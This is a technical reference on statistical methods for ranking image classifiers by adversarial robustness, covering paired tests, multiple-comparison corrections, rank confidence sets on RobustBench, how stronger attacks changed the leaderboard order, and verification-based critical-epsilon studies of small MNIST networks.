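Other leaderboards already use paired tests. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) ranks language models by how well they identify the meaning of a word in context, on 4,861 test items, and compares close competitors item by item. It correctly notes that a paired test can show which of two systems is better even when their separate intervals overlap. It also reports that systems with non-overlapping intervals often could not be separated once the shared difficulty of the items was taken into account, which is hard to believe. Whatever the correlation, the standard error of a difference can't be larger than the sum of the two separate standard errors. If two 95% intervals don't overlap, the difference is therefore also significant in a paired test at the same level, apart from small irregularities in computed intervals. A stricter level for the paired test or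 a mistake in the calculation would better explain the reported result.

### Twenty networks and 190 comparisons

A z of 2.83 is good evidence of a difference in robustness if the researcher chose the two networks before seeing the results. But readers of a leaderboard compare many pairs, and 20 networks make 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. If all 20 were equally robust, testing every pair at the 5% level would still produce about nine or ten false differences (own calculation).

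The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the error rate by the number of tests. Each of the 190 p-values must then be below 0.00026, which requires a z of about 3.65. This keeps the probability of even one false claim below 5%. Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee but finds more differences. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/190, the next with 0.05/189, and so on, until one is too large. That pair and all later ones count as undecided. The pair with z = 2.83 would pass only if at least 180 other pairs had passed before it (own calculation). This could happen, since most of the 190 pairs are not neighbours and many differ by several points.

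Simultaneous intervals also show the size of each difference. Chetverikov and colleagues describe how to compute them. A computer uses the covariances between the scores to simulate the random errors of all networks together many times. Each time, it divides the error in each pairwise difference by that difference's standard error and records the largest result in absolute value. The 95% quantile of these maxima replaces 1.96 as the multiplier for every interval, so that all intervals contain their true differences in about 95% of repeated samples. For 20 networks with equal standard errors and unrelated or equally correlated results, the multiplier is about 3.54 (own calculation). It is slightly smaller than Bonferroni's because the 190 differences all come from the same 20 scores.

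These intervals show how many networks are significantly better or worse than a given network, which limits its possible ranks. If three of 20 networks are significantly better and ten are significantly worse, its rank is between 4 and 10. This range is a confidence set for the rank. Mogstad, Romano, Shaikh and Wilhelm developed this method for rankings of neighbourhoods and of countries' school results.

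The next table applies it to some of RobustBench's top 20. The middle column treats the networks as if each had separate images. The last column assumes that any two networks with similar scores disagree on 800 images, as in the example with z = 1.41; this number is invented (own calculation):

| Listed rank | Best known robust accuracy | Possible ranks, separate images | Possible ranks, 800 disagreements |
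|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.71% | 1 to 3 | 1 to 2 |
| 2 | 73.10% | 1 to 4 | 1 to 2 |
| 5 | 70.69% | 3 to 7 | 3 to 6 |
| 10 | 67.31% | 7 to 14 | 8 to 11 |
| 20 | 63.35% | 15 to 20 | 16 to 20 |

So even without pairing, the leaderboard separates its top networks from its middle ones, but not most neighbours from each other. These sets are somewhat too narrow, because the 20 networks were selected by score. All 98 networks make 4,753 pairs, for which Bonferroni's multiplier is about 4.4. Adding candidates can make a ranking much less precise. *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2020) reports small confidence sets for the ranks of the 50 most populous US commuting zones by social mobility, but much less informative ones when all zones are included.

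Many readers only want to know which network is best. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, studied this question for reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error. They measured the uncertainty about which algorithm is best by counting those whose intervals overlap with the leader's. They found that the best algorithm is easier to identify when fewer are compared, unless another performs almost as well as the leader. Because their count relies on the overlap rule, it tends to keep too many candidates. Chetverikov and colleagues instead use simultaneous intervals for the differences to list all candidates that could be among the best. For first place on RobustBench, that list contains the top three networks if the images are treated as separate, and the top two with 800 disagreements per pair.

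*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) provides a useful term for the pairs that remain open. It calls the ranking of two models statistically unresolved if the simultaneous interval for their difference contains zero, and resolved if the interval excludes zero. The paper estimates differences in how much people like the models' answers, using about 140,000 votes between pairs of answers. For each of ten types of prompt, it lists a best estimate and a 95% confidence set for each of ten models' ranks. The estimated winner's confidence set contains only first place for just one type, prompts with very specific requests. For programming, the set runs from first to fourth.

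The same definition works for robust accuracy, where an unresolved ranking is also no evidence that two networks are equally robust. Avelar Menendez and colleagues explain that it is better to work with differences between scores than with ranks, because when scores are close, a tiny error in one can change a network's rank by one or more.

### Does a fixed test set have sampling error?

Someone could object that none of this applies to RobustBench, because every network is tested on the whole of a fixed test set and no one draws a sample. On this view, a confidence interval would add nothing to the finding that one network withstands AutoAttack on 38 more images than another.

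This is correct for those 10,000 images, and a competition that awards a prize for the highest score on a given test set needs no interval. But Croce and colleagues created RobustBench to show which ideas for training robust networks are the most successful, and people download its networks to use on other images. Both purposes require conclusions about images outside the test set, so the 10,000 images are a sample. The confidence interval estimates how much the gap would change with 10,000 new photographs from the same source. It does not cover photographs from a different source, and, as with the retrained copies discussed earlier, it does not show whether a training method would win again with another random seed.

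Croce and colleagues also measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 and on CINIC-10, whose images come partly from another source, and found a clear positive correlation with robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. This is good evidence that large differences between networks carry over to other images, but weak evidence about neighbours on the leaderboard, since a correlation across networks with very different scores can be high even if many neighbours swap places. CIFAR-10.1 is also too small to check whether neighbours keep their order. With its 2,021 images, the standard error of a gap is about 0.6 points even if the two networks' results differ on only 8% of the images, the same share as 800 out of 10,000 (own calculation).

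The leader's score on a public test set also tends to be slightly too high, for two reasons that the intervals don't account for. Researchers can see the test scores while they develop their networks, and they are more likely to publish a version that does well. Even without such tuning, the leader of a long list has probably had some luck. If 20 networks were equally robust and each pair disagreed on 800 images, the top score would on average be about 0.4 points above the group's mean (own calculation). This advantage would disappear on new images.

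### When a stronger attack changes the order

Attack-based scores are only upper bounds on robust accuracy, and testing on more images does not remove their bias. If AutoAttack misses more adversarial examples for one network than for another, it can rank the two incorrectly.

This happened at the top of the leaderboard. MeanSparse is an operator that researchers add to a trained network to suppress small variations in its internal signals. Under AutoAttack, the leading network scores 75.28% with MeanSparse and 73.71% without it. RobustBench also lists a stronger test, which uses PGD with automatic step sizes and computes gradients through a smooth approximation of the operator, because the operator itself can hide the direction the attack needs. Under this test, the score with MeanSparse fell to 73.10%, and the network dropped from first to second place.

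No confidence interval could have warned of this. The original lead of 1.57 points has a z of 2.55 even if we treat the images as separate, so the usual test would have declared the network with MeanSparse better, with a p-value of 0.01 (own calculation). The stronger attack lowered its score by 218 images, more than three times the gap that now separates the two. The same thing happened to two other networks with MeanSparse, one on CIFAR-10 and one on RobustBench's leaderboard for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. In all three cases the operator appeared to help under AutoAttack, and in all three the network ended up below the original once the attack took the operator into account:

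| Original network | Score without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Readers who use only the AutoAttack column still get the old ranking. For example, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a study of how much ordinary accuracy robust networks lose, names the MeanSparse network as the most robust on CIFAR-10, with 75.28%.

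A larger correction affected SODEF, a defence built on another network from the leaderboard. Its score under AutoAttack is 71.28%, which would put it in fourth place. Adversarial examples created for the underlying network then lowered SODEF's score to 64.20%, below the 66.56% of the network it was meant to improve. It is now in 16th place.

These corrections are uneven because researchers put more effort into attacking some networks than others. They are more likely to design a new attack when a network has an unusual component to target, while an ordinary network may keep its AutoAttack score because nobody has tried anything else. For ordinary networks, however, better attacks have so far made little difference. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* reports that its attack succeeded on more images than AutoAttack for every robust network it tested, but on the CIFAR-100 leaderboard it lowered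 the top network's score by only 0.01 points and the fifth-place network's by 0.06.

Weaker attacks can matter more. To save time, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and cuts the number of attack steps from 100 to 40, and its scores are about 0.5 points higher than RobustBench's. It argues that this doesn't affect comparisons because all networks are tested the same way. That is reasonable for gaps of several points, but weaker attacks may raise some networks' scores more than others', and half a point is about the median gap between neighbours in the top 20.

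*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found a rank correlation of 0.64 between models' robustness under a milder attack protocol and under AutoAttack, with substantial changes in the order of the models. The accuracy of nearly all those models collapsed under AutoAttack, so the result mostly concerns networks that would not be competitive on RobustBench. It still shows that a ranking from weak attacks can be a poor guide to robustness against strong ones.

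Combining attacks gives at least a partial check. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) presents AttackBench, which runs many attacks on the same networks and scores each attack by how close it comes to the best combined result. An attack that falls far short of that result on certain networks is a poor basis for ranking them. However, the combined result is still an upper bound on robustness.

Only a proof gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. For one entry near the bottom of the leaderboard, a small five-layer network trained for verification, RobustBench lists a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% and an attack-based score of 32.64%. The network's true robust accuracy on the test set must lie between the two, so the attacks overestimated it by at most 0.4 points. RobustBench lists no lower bound for the top networks, and Croce and colleagues note that certified scores often greatly underestimate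 the robustness of networks that were not trained for certification.

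## Twelve digit classifiers whose ranking depends on the perturbation size

RobustBench ranks networks at one fixed perturbation size. With much smaller networks, researchers can use a complete verifier to find the critical ε of each image, which gives the robust accuracy at every perturbation size. Bosman and colleagues did this for 12 MNIST digit classifiers, using the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images. The order of some pairs of networks reversed as ε grew, so a ranking at one perturbation size may not hold at another, even if it is based on many images.

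### Searching for the critical ε

The 12 networks are common test cases in verification research, and all were trained with standard methods, without adversarial examples. For each network, Bosman and colleagues kept only the images that it classified correctly, which left 2,301 network-image pairs.

They considered 200 perturbation sizes under l∞, from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002. A network that is robust at one size is also robust at every smaller one, so a binary search can avoid checking all 200. It checks the middle of the range, discards half of it and repeats. Because a single check could run up to the one-hour time limit, they ran two checks in parallel, at one third and two thirds of the remaining range.

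Suppose the true critical ε is 0.036. The first two checks are at 0.133 and 0.267. As soon as the verifier finds an adversarial example at 0.133, the program stops the other check, which is now pointless. The next two checks are at 0.045 and 0.089, and the search continues until the verifier has proved robustness at 0.035 and found an adversarial example at 0.037. The program records 0.035.

On the training images, this took an average of 12 checks and just under two hours per image. Running one check at a time took 46% longer from start to finish but used 20% less total computing time (own calculation). Time-outs and memory errors left a gap wider than one step for only 61 of the 2,301 combinations. The recorded values are all lower bounds, but for these networks they are mostly tight.

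### Two networks that change places

Bosman and colleagues illustrate the reversal with two networks, `net` and `relu_4_1024`. At ε = 0.012, a common choice in earlier studies, `net` has a robust accuracy of 100% on the training images and `relu_4_1024` has 93%. At ε = 0.04, `net` has 49% and `relu_4_1024` has 66%. These percentages are calculated from the images that each network classifies correctly, 99 for `net` and 93 for `relu_4_1024`.

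The two robustness distributions have different shapes. The most fragile image for `net` has a critical ε of 0.013, and the average is 0.042. For `relu_4_1024`, the minimum is lower (0.005) but the average is higher (0.073). In a plot of robust accuracy against ε, the curve for `net` starts to fall later but then drops steeply. The curves cross, so `net` is more robust at values of ε below the crossing and `relu_4_1024` is more robust above it.

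With log-normal distributions, such crossings are the rule. If the logarithm of critical ε has mean μ and standard deviation σ, robust accuracy at a given ε is

Φ((μ − ln ε)/σ)

where Φ is again the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. For two networks A and B, these expressions are equal at

ln ε = (μ_B σ_A − μ_A σ_B) / (σ_A − σ_B)

so the curves cross exactly once whenever the two spreads differ. Log-normal curves that match each network's average and its robust accuracy at 0.04 have spreads of about 0.33 for `net` and 0.75 for `relu_4_1024`, and they cross near ε = 0.031, where both networks would have a robust accuracy of 78% (own calculation).

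Many crossings don't matter, because they occur at perturbation sizes where both networks are robust on nearly all images or on almost none. Among the 12 networks, `relu_4_1024` is more robust than the least robust one, `nn`, over the whole range, but its ranking relative to `net_256x6` reverses between 0.06 and 0.08. When two networks cross in the middle of the range, the choice of ε determines which one appears more robust in a study that reports a single ε.

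### How firmly the images support each order

The counts behind the percentages are probably 99 of 99 for `net` and 87 of 93 for `relu_4_1024` at ε = 0.012, and 49 of 99 and 62 of 93 at ε = 0.04. The table treats the networks as if each had its own sample. It uses intervals for the difference built from Wilson intervals, since the usual formula fails for a score of 100% (own calculation):

| ε | Denominator | `net` | `relu_4_1024` | Leader | 95% interval for the lead, in points |
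|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | Correctly classified | 100% | 93.5% | `net` by 6.5 points | 1.4 to 13.4 |
| 0.012 | All 100 images | 99% | 87% | `net` by 12 points | 5.1 to 20.0 |
| 0.04 | Correctly classified | 49.5% | 66.7% | `relu_4_1024` by 17.2 points | 3.2 to 30.2 |
| 0.04 | All 100 images | 49% | 62% | `relu_4_1024` by 13 points | −0.7 to 26.1 |

Both orders are significant with the denominator that Bosman and colleagues use. Under the overlap rule, neither would be, because the separate intervals overlap at both perturbation sizes. At ε = 0.012, they run from 96.3% to 100% and from 86.6% to 97.0%, and at ε = 0.04, from 39.9% to 59.2% and from 56.6% to 75.4%.

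The evidence at ε = 0.012 is weaker than it appears, however. It consists of six images on which `relu_4_1024` fails, and `net` may have misclassified one of them. The exact paired test gives a p-value of 0.03 for six disagreements that all favour `net`, and 0.06 for five (own calculation). The grid can also overcount failures for `relu_4_1024`. An image with a recorded value of 0.011 counts as a failure at 0.012, although its true critical ε could be anywhere up to 0.013, and `net` has no such images.

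Bosman and colleagues also chose these two networks as an illustration after seeing the results of all 12. With 66 possible pairs, at least one was likely to show a striking reversal by chance, so p-values between 0.01 and 0.06 are weak evidence.

Bosman, Münz and colleagues provide a better check in *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions*, where they test the same two networks on new images. They use 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images, with 100 randomly chosen images of each digit in each set. At ε = 0.04, they report a robust accuracy of 40.4% for `net` and 71.9% for `relu_4_1024`. The 95% interval for `relu_4_1024`'s lead runs from about 27 to 36 points, so the order is clear. At ε = 0.012, the accuracies are 94.8% and 93.9%, and the interval for `net`'s lead runs from −1.2 to 3.0 points (own calculation).

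These are shares of the correctly classified images, since `relu_4_1024` classified fewer than 93.9% of the images correctly in either set. Counting all 1,000 images raises `net`'s lead at 0.012 to 4.6 points if the scores come from the test set, or to 7.2 points if they come from the training set. Both leads are significant (own calculation). The reversal therefore holds if misclassified images count as failures, but it remains unclear which network is better at 0.012 among correctly classified images.

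### Leaving out the images a network gets wrong

The choice of denominator matters more when networks differ widely in accuracy. Bosman and colleagues list test accuracies from 0.757 for `nn` to 0.996 for `net`. The upper figure is probably too high, because the per-digit accuracies for `net` in the per-class study average 0.978 (own calculation), but the range is still large.

Suppose that network C classifies 76 of 100 images correctly and is robust on 72 of them, while network D classifies 98 correctly and is robust on 88. C is robust on 94.7% of the images it classifies correctly, compared with 89.8% for D, but D is robust on 88% of all images, compared with 72% for C. The first comparison favours C because it leaves out the 24 images that C misclassifies, many of which D classifies correctly but with a small critical ε.

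A ranking by average critical ε can also change, depending on whether misclassified images are counted. On the training images, `relu_4_1024` has the highest average of the 12 networks, 0.073, followed by `net_256x4` and `relu_9_200` at 0.072. But `relu_4_1024` misclassified seven images and `net_256x4` only two. Bosman, Münz and colleagues point out that a misclassified image has, in effect, a critical ε of 0. Including these zeros lowers the averages to 0.068 for `relu_4_1024` and 0.071 for `net_256x4`, which reverses their order (own calculation). Neither order would be statistically significant, since the standard error of each average is roughly 0.004.

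Both denominators can be useful. Counting all images shows how often a network gives the right answer under attack, which matters most to someone about to deploy it. Counting only correctly classified images separates robustness from ordinary accuracy, but the two networks are then tested on different sets of images. Using only the images that both networks classify correctly avoids this problem and allows a paired comparison, but these images are easier than average and the result applies only to such images.

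### What the Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests can miss

Bosman and colleagues also find that the critical ε values of 11 of the 12 networks are consistent with a log-normal distribution, and that no network's values differ significantly between training and test images. They infer that a modest number of images, even training images, is enough to describe a network's robustness. Both findings rely on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which would have missed fairly large deviations in samples of this size.

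The test compares two cumulative curves, which show for each ε the share of images whose critical ε is at or below it. When the test checks for a log-normal distribution, one curve comes from the sample and the other from the log-normal formula. When it compares training with test images, both curves come from samples. The test statistic is the largest vertical distance between the curves. With 99 images, the test rejects a fixed log-normal curve at the 5% level if this distance exceeds 14 percentage points. For two samples of 99 images each, the threshold is 19 points (own calculation).

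Even the 14-point threshold is too lenient if the log-normal curve was fitted to the same images. A fitted curve lies closer to the sample than the true curve would, so large distances are rarer. Lilliefors pointed out that this makes the standard tables invalid and calculated new ones for the normal distribution, which also work for the logarithms of log-normal values. According to Real Statistics, a website on statistical methods, the uncorrected test is too conservative, meaning it rejects too rarely. With Lilliefors's correction, the threshold for 99 images is about 9 points (own calculation).

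Bosman and colleagues describe only the standard test and mention no correction. If they fitted each curve to the values they tested, their test would wrongly reject a true log-normal distribution in well under 1% of cases (own calculation). In that case, the rejection for `net_256x4` is strong evidence against a log-normal distribution for that network, but the other 11 results provide little evidence either way. *Revisiting the critical values of the Lilliefors test* (Blain, 2014) discusses the mistake of fitting and testing on the same values without a correction in studies of weather and farming. The software package described in CRAN's *Lilliefors-Corrected Kolmogorov-Smirnov Goodness-of-Fit Tests* (2026) is one easy way to make the correction, and it covers log-normal distributions.

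A poor fit does the most harm at the low end of the distribution, which determines the robustness margin. A log-normal curve that matches `relu_4_1024`'s average and its robust accuracy at 0.04 predicts that 98% of images are robust at 0.012, but the observed share was 93.5% (own calculation), or six fragile images instead of two. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would not detect a deviation of 4 or 5 points, whichever threshold it used.

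In an appendix, Bosman and colleagues compare the 100 training images with 400 others for five of the networks. The averages are similar, for example 0.072 and 0.067 for `relu_9_200`, and the test finds no significant difference for any of the five. This is mildly reassuring, although the test could have missed a gap of about 15 points between the curves (own calculation). A figure's caption indicates that the test no longer supported the log-normal distribution with 400 images, but the accompanying table's caption states that it did. If the figure's caption is right, a likely reason is that four times as many images halve the threshold, so the test detects smaller deviations. The caption instead gives the reason that the test becomes too conservative in large samples, but a conservative test rejects too rarely, not too often. Some of the deviations may come from the grid, since up to 6%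 of `net_256x2`'s images probably share a single recorded value (own calculation). The log-normal distribution no longer looks exact with 400 images, but it may still be a useful approximation.

The finding about training and test images has a similar weakness. The average critical ε is lower on the test images for 10 of the 12 networks and equal for the other two. The average reduction is 7% (own calculation). Each difference is small. For `relu_9_200`, it is 0.005, with a standard error of about 0.0055. The 12 results also aren't independent, because all the networks were tested on the same images, and an unusually hard set of test images would lower every average. But the pattern is what we would expect if the networks were slightly less robust on images they had not seen in training.

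The larger samples in the per-class study support this suspicion. With 1,000 training and 1,000 test images, Bosman, Münz and colleagues found a significant difference between the two sets for `net`, one of the networks that had shown no difference with 100 images of each kind. They also compared training and test images separately for each digit in three networks. Seven of these 30 comparisons were significant, although chance would produce only one or two. Test images are therefore the better choice for measuring how robust a network is on new images.

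### How much shared images help

The gain from shared images depends on the correlation between two networks' results, which Bosman and colleagues measured with rank correlations. A rank correlation is 1 if the images have the same order from fragile to robust for both networks, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. On the training images, the correlations ranged from 0.18 for `net` and `relu_4_1024` to 0.82 for `relu_6_100` and `relu_6_200`, which have the same number of layers but different widths. The average over all pairs was 0.55 on the training images and 0.39 on the test images.

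Suppose that we want to compare two networks' average log critical ε. A difference on the log scale corresponds to a ratio, so a difference of 0.10 means that one network's typical critical ε is about 10% higher. If both networks have a spread of σ and the correlation between their log values is ρ, the covariance formula from the previous section gives a standard error of

σ √(2(1 − ρ)/n)

The table uses a spread of 0.5, which fits `relu_9_200`, and converts the rank correlations into ordinary ones on the assumption that the log values follow a joint bell curve (own calculation):

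| Comparison | Rank correlation | Smallest significant ratio with 100 images | Separate images per network for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate images | 0 | 1.15 | 100 |
| `net` and `relu_4_1024`, training images | 0.18 | 1.13 | 120 |
| Average pair, test images | 0.39 | 1.11 | 170 |
| Average pair, training images | 0.55 | 1.10 | 230 |
| `relu_6_100` and `relu_6_200`, training images | 0.82 | 1.06 | 600 |

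For an average pair on test images, a comparison using 100 shared images is as precise as one using about 170 separate images for each network. Sharing images takes no extra work, but the gain is much smaller than for nearly identical networks. It is smallest for the pair in the reversal example, and even smaller than it appears from the table, because the covariance term has less effect when the two spreads differ.

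A researcher planning a comparison should use the correlation from test images, because the one from training images would make the expected precision too optimistic. Bosman and colleagues suggest that training makes the networks' robustness more similar on the images they learned from than on new ones. For `relu_9_200` and `relu_3_50`, the correlation fell from 0.74 on training images to 0.27 on test images. With fewer than 100 images, a single correlation is uncertain by roughly 0.1 in either direction (own calculation), but this fall is too large to be due to chance alone.

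### Which digits are in the sample

Bosman, Münz and colleagues also found that one network could be more robust than another on one digit but less robust on a different one. The order of two such networks by average robustness therefore depends on how often each digit appears in the sample.

In a random sample of 100 images, the number of images of any one digit will usually be between 4 and 16 (own calculation). The ordinary confidence interval already allows for this variation, which is part of the sampling error. Fixing the number of images per digit, as in the per-class study, removes this source of error, but the gain may be small. For `relu_4_1024`, test accuracy ranges from 82.9% on eights to 99.7% on ones, but differences between digits account for only about 5% of the variance in whether an image is classified correctly (own calculation). The share could be larger for critical ε.

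A larger sample from MNIST does not help if the digits have different frequencies in the intended application. A network that reads prices, for example, will encounter a higher proportion of zeros and nines. Researchers can calculate a score for each digit and weight the scores by the expected frequencies, but ten images of each digit are too few to estimate these scores precisely. Researchers can also give more weight to digits for which mistakes are more serious.

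### Robustly trained networks and verification gaps

The 12 networks are convenient to verify because they are small and were trained in the ordinary way. Bosman and colleagues repeated the analysis on networks trained adversarially, that is, on adversarial examples created during training. They created the examples in two ways, with PGD and with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which is faster and takes a single step.

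Adversarial training made the networks far more robust. For `relu_4_1024`, the average critical ε on correctly classified training images rose from 0.073 to 0.244 with FGSM and 0.290 with PGD, increases many times larger than the sampling error. It is less certain which of the two methods gives more robustness. On the test images, the average was 0.290 with PGD and 0.223 with FGSM, but the PGD network classified only 77 of the 100 images correctly, while the FGSM network classified all 100. If misclassified images are counted as 0, both averages are 0.223 (own calculation).

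The log-normal distribution mostly does not fit these networks. The test rejected it for both adversarially trained versions of `nn` and for the FGSM version of `relu_4_1024`, on both training and test images. For the PGD version of `relu_4_1024`, the test rejected it only on the test images. Because the uncorrected test rejects so rarely, these rejections are clear evidence of a poor fit. Formulas that assume a log-normal distribution, such as the one for the crossing point, are therefore unreliable here, but an interval for the difference in robust accuracy does not need this assumption.

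The verifier also timed out more often on the FGSM version of `nn` (209 times) than on the ordinary version (three times), partly because robust networks have to be checked at larger perturbation sizes, which are harder to analyze. *FocusBranch* shows a similar effect under the l0 norm. Its verifier settled 99.8% of cases when an attacker could change three pixels, but only 86.6% when the attacker could change five. Time-outs therefore lower the recorded values of robust networks more than those of fragile ones.

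Bosman and colleagues measure this with the verification gap, the distance between the largest perturbation size that the verifier proved safe and the smallest at which it found an adversarial example. The true critical ε lies between the two. For the fully connected MNIST networks, the average gap stays at 0.002 to 0.003 even after adversarial training, which is about one step of the grid. For convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, it is much larger. The table shows three versions of one such network, convMedG, on MNIST test images (the last column is an own calculation):

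| Training | Average proven ε | Average gap | Range for the average critical ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.127 | 0.016 | 0.127 to 0.143 |
| PGD with perturbations up to 0.1 | 0.133 | 0.053 | 0.133 to 0.186 |
| PGD with perturbations up to 0.3 | 0.288 | 0.036 | 0.288 to 0.324 |

The third version is clearly the most robust on these images. The order of the first two is unknown because their ranges overlap. As with the time-outs in the verification competition, a faster verifier or a longer time limit could settle the order, but more images would not.

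The average for the second version also leaves out 16 images for which the verifier settled no query. On CIFAR-10, the share of such images ranged from 19% to 62%, depending on the network, and Bosman and colleagues excluded these networks from further analysis. They chose not to replace unsolved images with ones that were easier to verify, because that would have biased the sample. They were right, and the same reasoning applies to averages that drop the unsolved images.

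A cautious way to show that network A is more robust than network B is to subtract the size of B's smallest known adversarial perturbation from A's proven value for each image, then compute a confidence interval for the average difference. An image unsolved for A counts as 0, and one unsolved for B counts as the largest perturbation size searched. If the interval lies above zero, neither the time-outs nor the choice of images is likely to explain A's lead.

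## Three digit classifiers and the number of images needed to separate them

Estimating the robustness margin takes more images than estimating an average, because the margin depends on the most fragile images, which are rare in any sample. Kielhöfer and colleagues tested how many images it takes to tell reliably which of two small digit classifiers has the larger margin. About 100 per network were enough if they assumed critical ε is log-normal. Without that assumption, they needed at least 200. Both numbers depend on the spread of critical ε and on the gap between the two margins, and a short formula can adapt them to other networks.

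### The experiment

The three networks are `net`, `net_256x4` and `relu_4_1024`, all from the group of 12 in the previous section. Kielhöfer and colleagues chose `relu_4_1024` for its high average critical ε, `net` because its lowest critical ε was higher than any other network's, and `net_256x4` as a typical case. They used the first 100 images of each digit, about 1,000 in total. They found each image's critical ε under l∞ with a complete verifier, on the same grid of perturbation sizes in steps of 0.002. Only correctly classified images count, so the set of images differs slightly between networks.

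Kielhöfer and colleagues pooled these critical ε values for each network and drew samples of 10 to 850 values from each pool with replacement, so the same image could appear more than once in a sample. From each sample they computed two 95% intervals for the margin that 95% of images reach. One interval makes no assumption about the shape of the robustness distribution, and the other assumes it is log-normal. They repeated this 1,000 times for each sample size, applied the overlap rule to each of the three pairs of networks, and counted how often the rule picked the right network, the wrong one or neither.

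The ranking given by the distribution-free interval at 850 draws was treated as correct. In that ranking, `net` and `relu_4_1024` are tied, and both have a larger margin than `net_256x4`. An earlier analysis had ranked the three networks differently.

For the two pairs with a winner, about 100 draws were enough to identify it reliably with log-normal intervals, and about 200 with distribution-free intervals. With fewer draws, the intervals usually overlapped instead of giving the wrong winner. For the pair that counted as equal, however, fewer than 20 draws often gave distribution-free intervals that did not overlap, which produced a false winner. The log-normal intervals did not have this problem, even with ten draws.

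Halving the number of images saves a lot of computation. Kielhöfer's *Robustness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), a thesis on the same networks, lists total running times for about 1,000 test images of 4,049 hours for `net`, 9,631 for `net_256x4` and 10,792 for `relu_4_1024`, or roughly 4 to 11 hours per image (own calculation).

### An interval that assumes nothing about the shape

The distribution-free interval uses only the order of the critical ε values. Let m be the true margin, so that 5% of all images have a critical ε below m. In a random sample of n images, the number K with a critical ε below m follows a binomial distribution with n trials and probability 0.05. *Confidence interval for a median and other quantiles*, a section of a medical statistics textbook, also starts from this binomial distribution and describes the result as a method for large samples.

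Now sort the sample from the smallest value to the largest, and take the value in position l as the lower end of the interval and the value in position u as the upper end. The lower end is at or below m if at least l of the values are. The upper end is at or above m if at most u − 1 values are below m. The interval therefore contains m when K is between l and u − 1, which has the probability

F(u − 1) − F(l − 1)

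where F(k) is the binomial probability of at most k images below m. EnvStats' *Estimate Quantiles of a Distribution Nonparametrically*, the documentation of a function in a statistics package, gives the same formula. It adds that the coverage is exact for continuous values and at least this high for discrete ones. Rounding to a grid therefore does not reduce the coverage, as long as the target is the margin of the rounded values.

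A 95% interval usually allows an error of 2.5% at each end, so F(l − 1) must be at most 2.5% and F(u − 1) at least 97.5%. With 100 images, the probability that none is below m is 0.6%, and the probability that at most one is below m is 3.7%, which is too high. So l − 1 must be 0, and the lower end is the smallest value in the sample. At the other end, F(9) is 97.2% and F(10) is 98.8%, so the upper end is the 11th smallest value. The interval's coverage is 98.3% (own calculation). It exceeds 95% because positions are whole numbers, and moving either end inward by one position would allow more than 2.5% error there.

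Kielhöfer and colleagues give a slightly different rule. They set F(l − 1) equal to 2.5% and F(u − 1) equal to 97.5%, and solve for the positions:

l = B(0.025) + 1 and u = B(0.975) + 1

where B(p) is the smallest count k for which F(k) is at least p. An exact solution rarely exists, so B rounds up. Rounding up is safe at the upper end, where it widens the interval. At the lower end it narrows the interval and allows an error of more than 2.5%. *Better Confidence Intervals for Quantiles* (2016) derives the same interval but leaves out the "+ 1" for the lower position. With 100 images, the rule from the robustness-margin experiment starts the interval at the second value instead of the first.

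### Why small samples produced false winners

With 100 images, the extra 1 happens to do little harm. It reduces the coverage from 98.3% to 95.1%. In small samples the damage is much greater, as the following table shows. Its last column applies the overlap rule to two networks with identical robustness distributions, each tested on its own sample (own calculation):

| Images | Positions of the two ends | Actual coverage | Samples in which the whole interval is too high | False winners between identical networks |
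|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1st and 3rd | 39% | 60% | 21% |
| 20 | 1st and 4th | 63% | 36% | 11% |
| 50 | 1st and 7th | 91% | 8% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 2nd and 11th | 95% | 4% | 0.5% |

In 60% of samples of ten images, no image has a value below the true margin. The smallest value in the sample and the whole interval then lie above the margin, by an amount that depends on chance. If one network's smallest value is far above its margin and the other's is not, the two intervals can easily fail to overlap.

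The false-winner rate is higher if the two networks have the same margin but different spreads. When one spread is twice the other, the rate is roughly 30% with ten images and 15% with 20, and the false winner is usually the network with the larger spread (own calculation). The spreads of `net` and `relu_4_1024` differ by about this much, so if Kielhöfer and colleagues ran the rule as printed, the index error explains their false winners below 20 images. They attribute these false winners to the estimator's high variance in small samples.

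The ten invented images at the start of this reference show the same effect. Network A's three smallest values are 0.021, 0.022 and 0.024, and network B's are 0.006, 0.009 and 0.016. The printed rule gives intervals of 0.021 to 0.024 for A and 0.006 to 0.016 for B, which do not overlap, so A counts as more robust. Ten images can't establish that A has the larger margin without an assumption about the shape of the distributions, though it may well have.

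A valid lower end requires at least one image below the margin in 97.5% of samples. The probability of finding none is 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 2.5% at n = 72. With fewer images, even the smallest value in the sample is not a safe lower end, and the only safe choice is 0, the smallest possible critical ε. The intervals of any two networks then both start at 0 and always overlap. With valid 95% intervals of this kind, the overlap rule therefore can't show which of two networks is more robust when each is tested on fewer than 72 images, however different they are (own calculation).

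Someone who only needs a guarantee for one network can put the whole 5% error at the lower end. Then 59 images are enough, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just below 5%. With 95% confidence, at least 95% of all images from the same source have a critical ε no smaller than the smallest of the 59. If the network has to withstand attacks on 99% of images instead of 95%, a two-sided 95% interval needs at least 368 images instead of 72 (own calculation).

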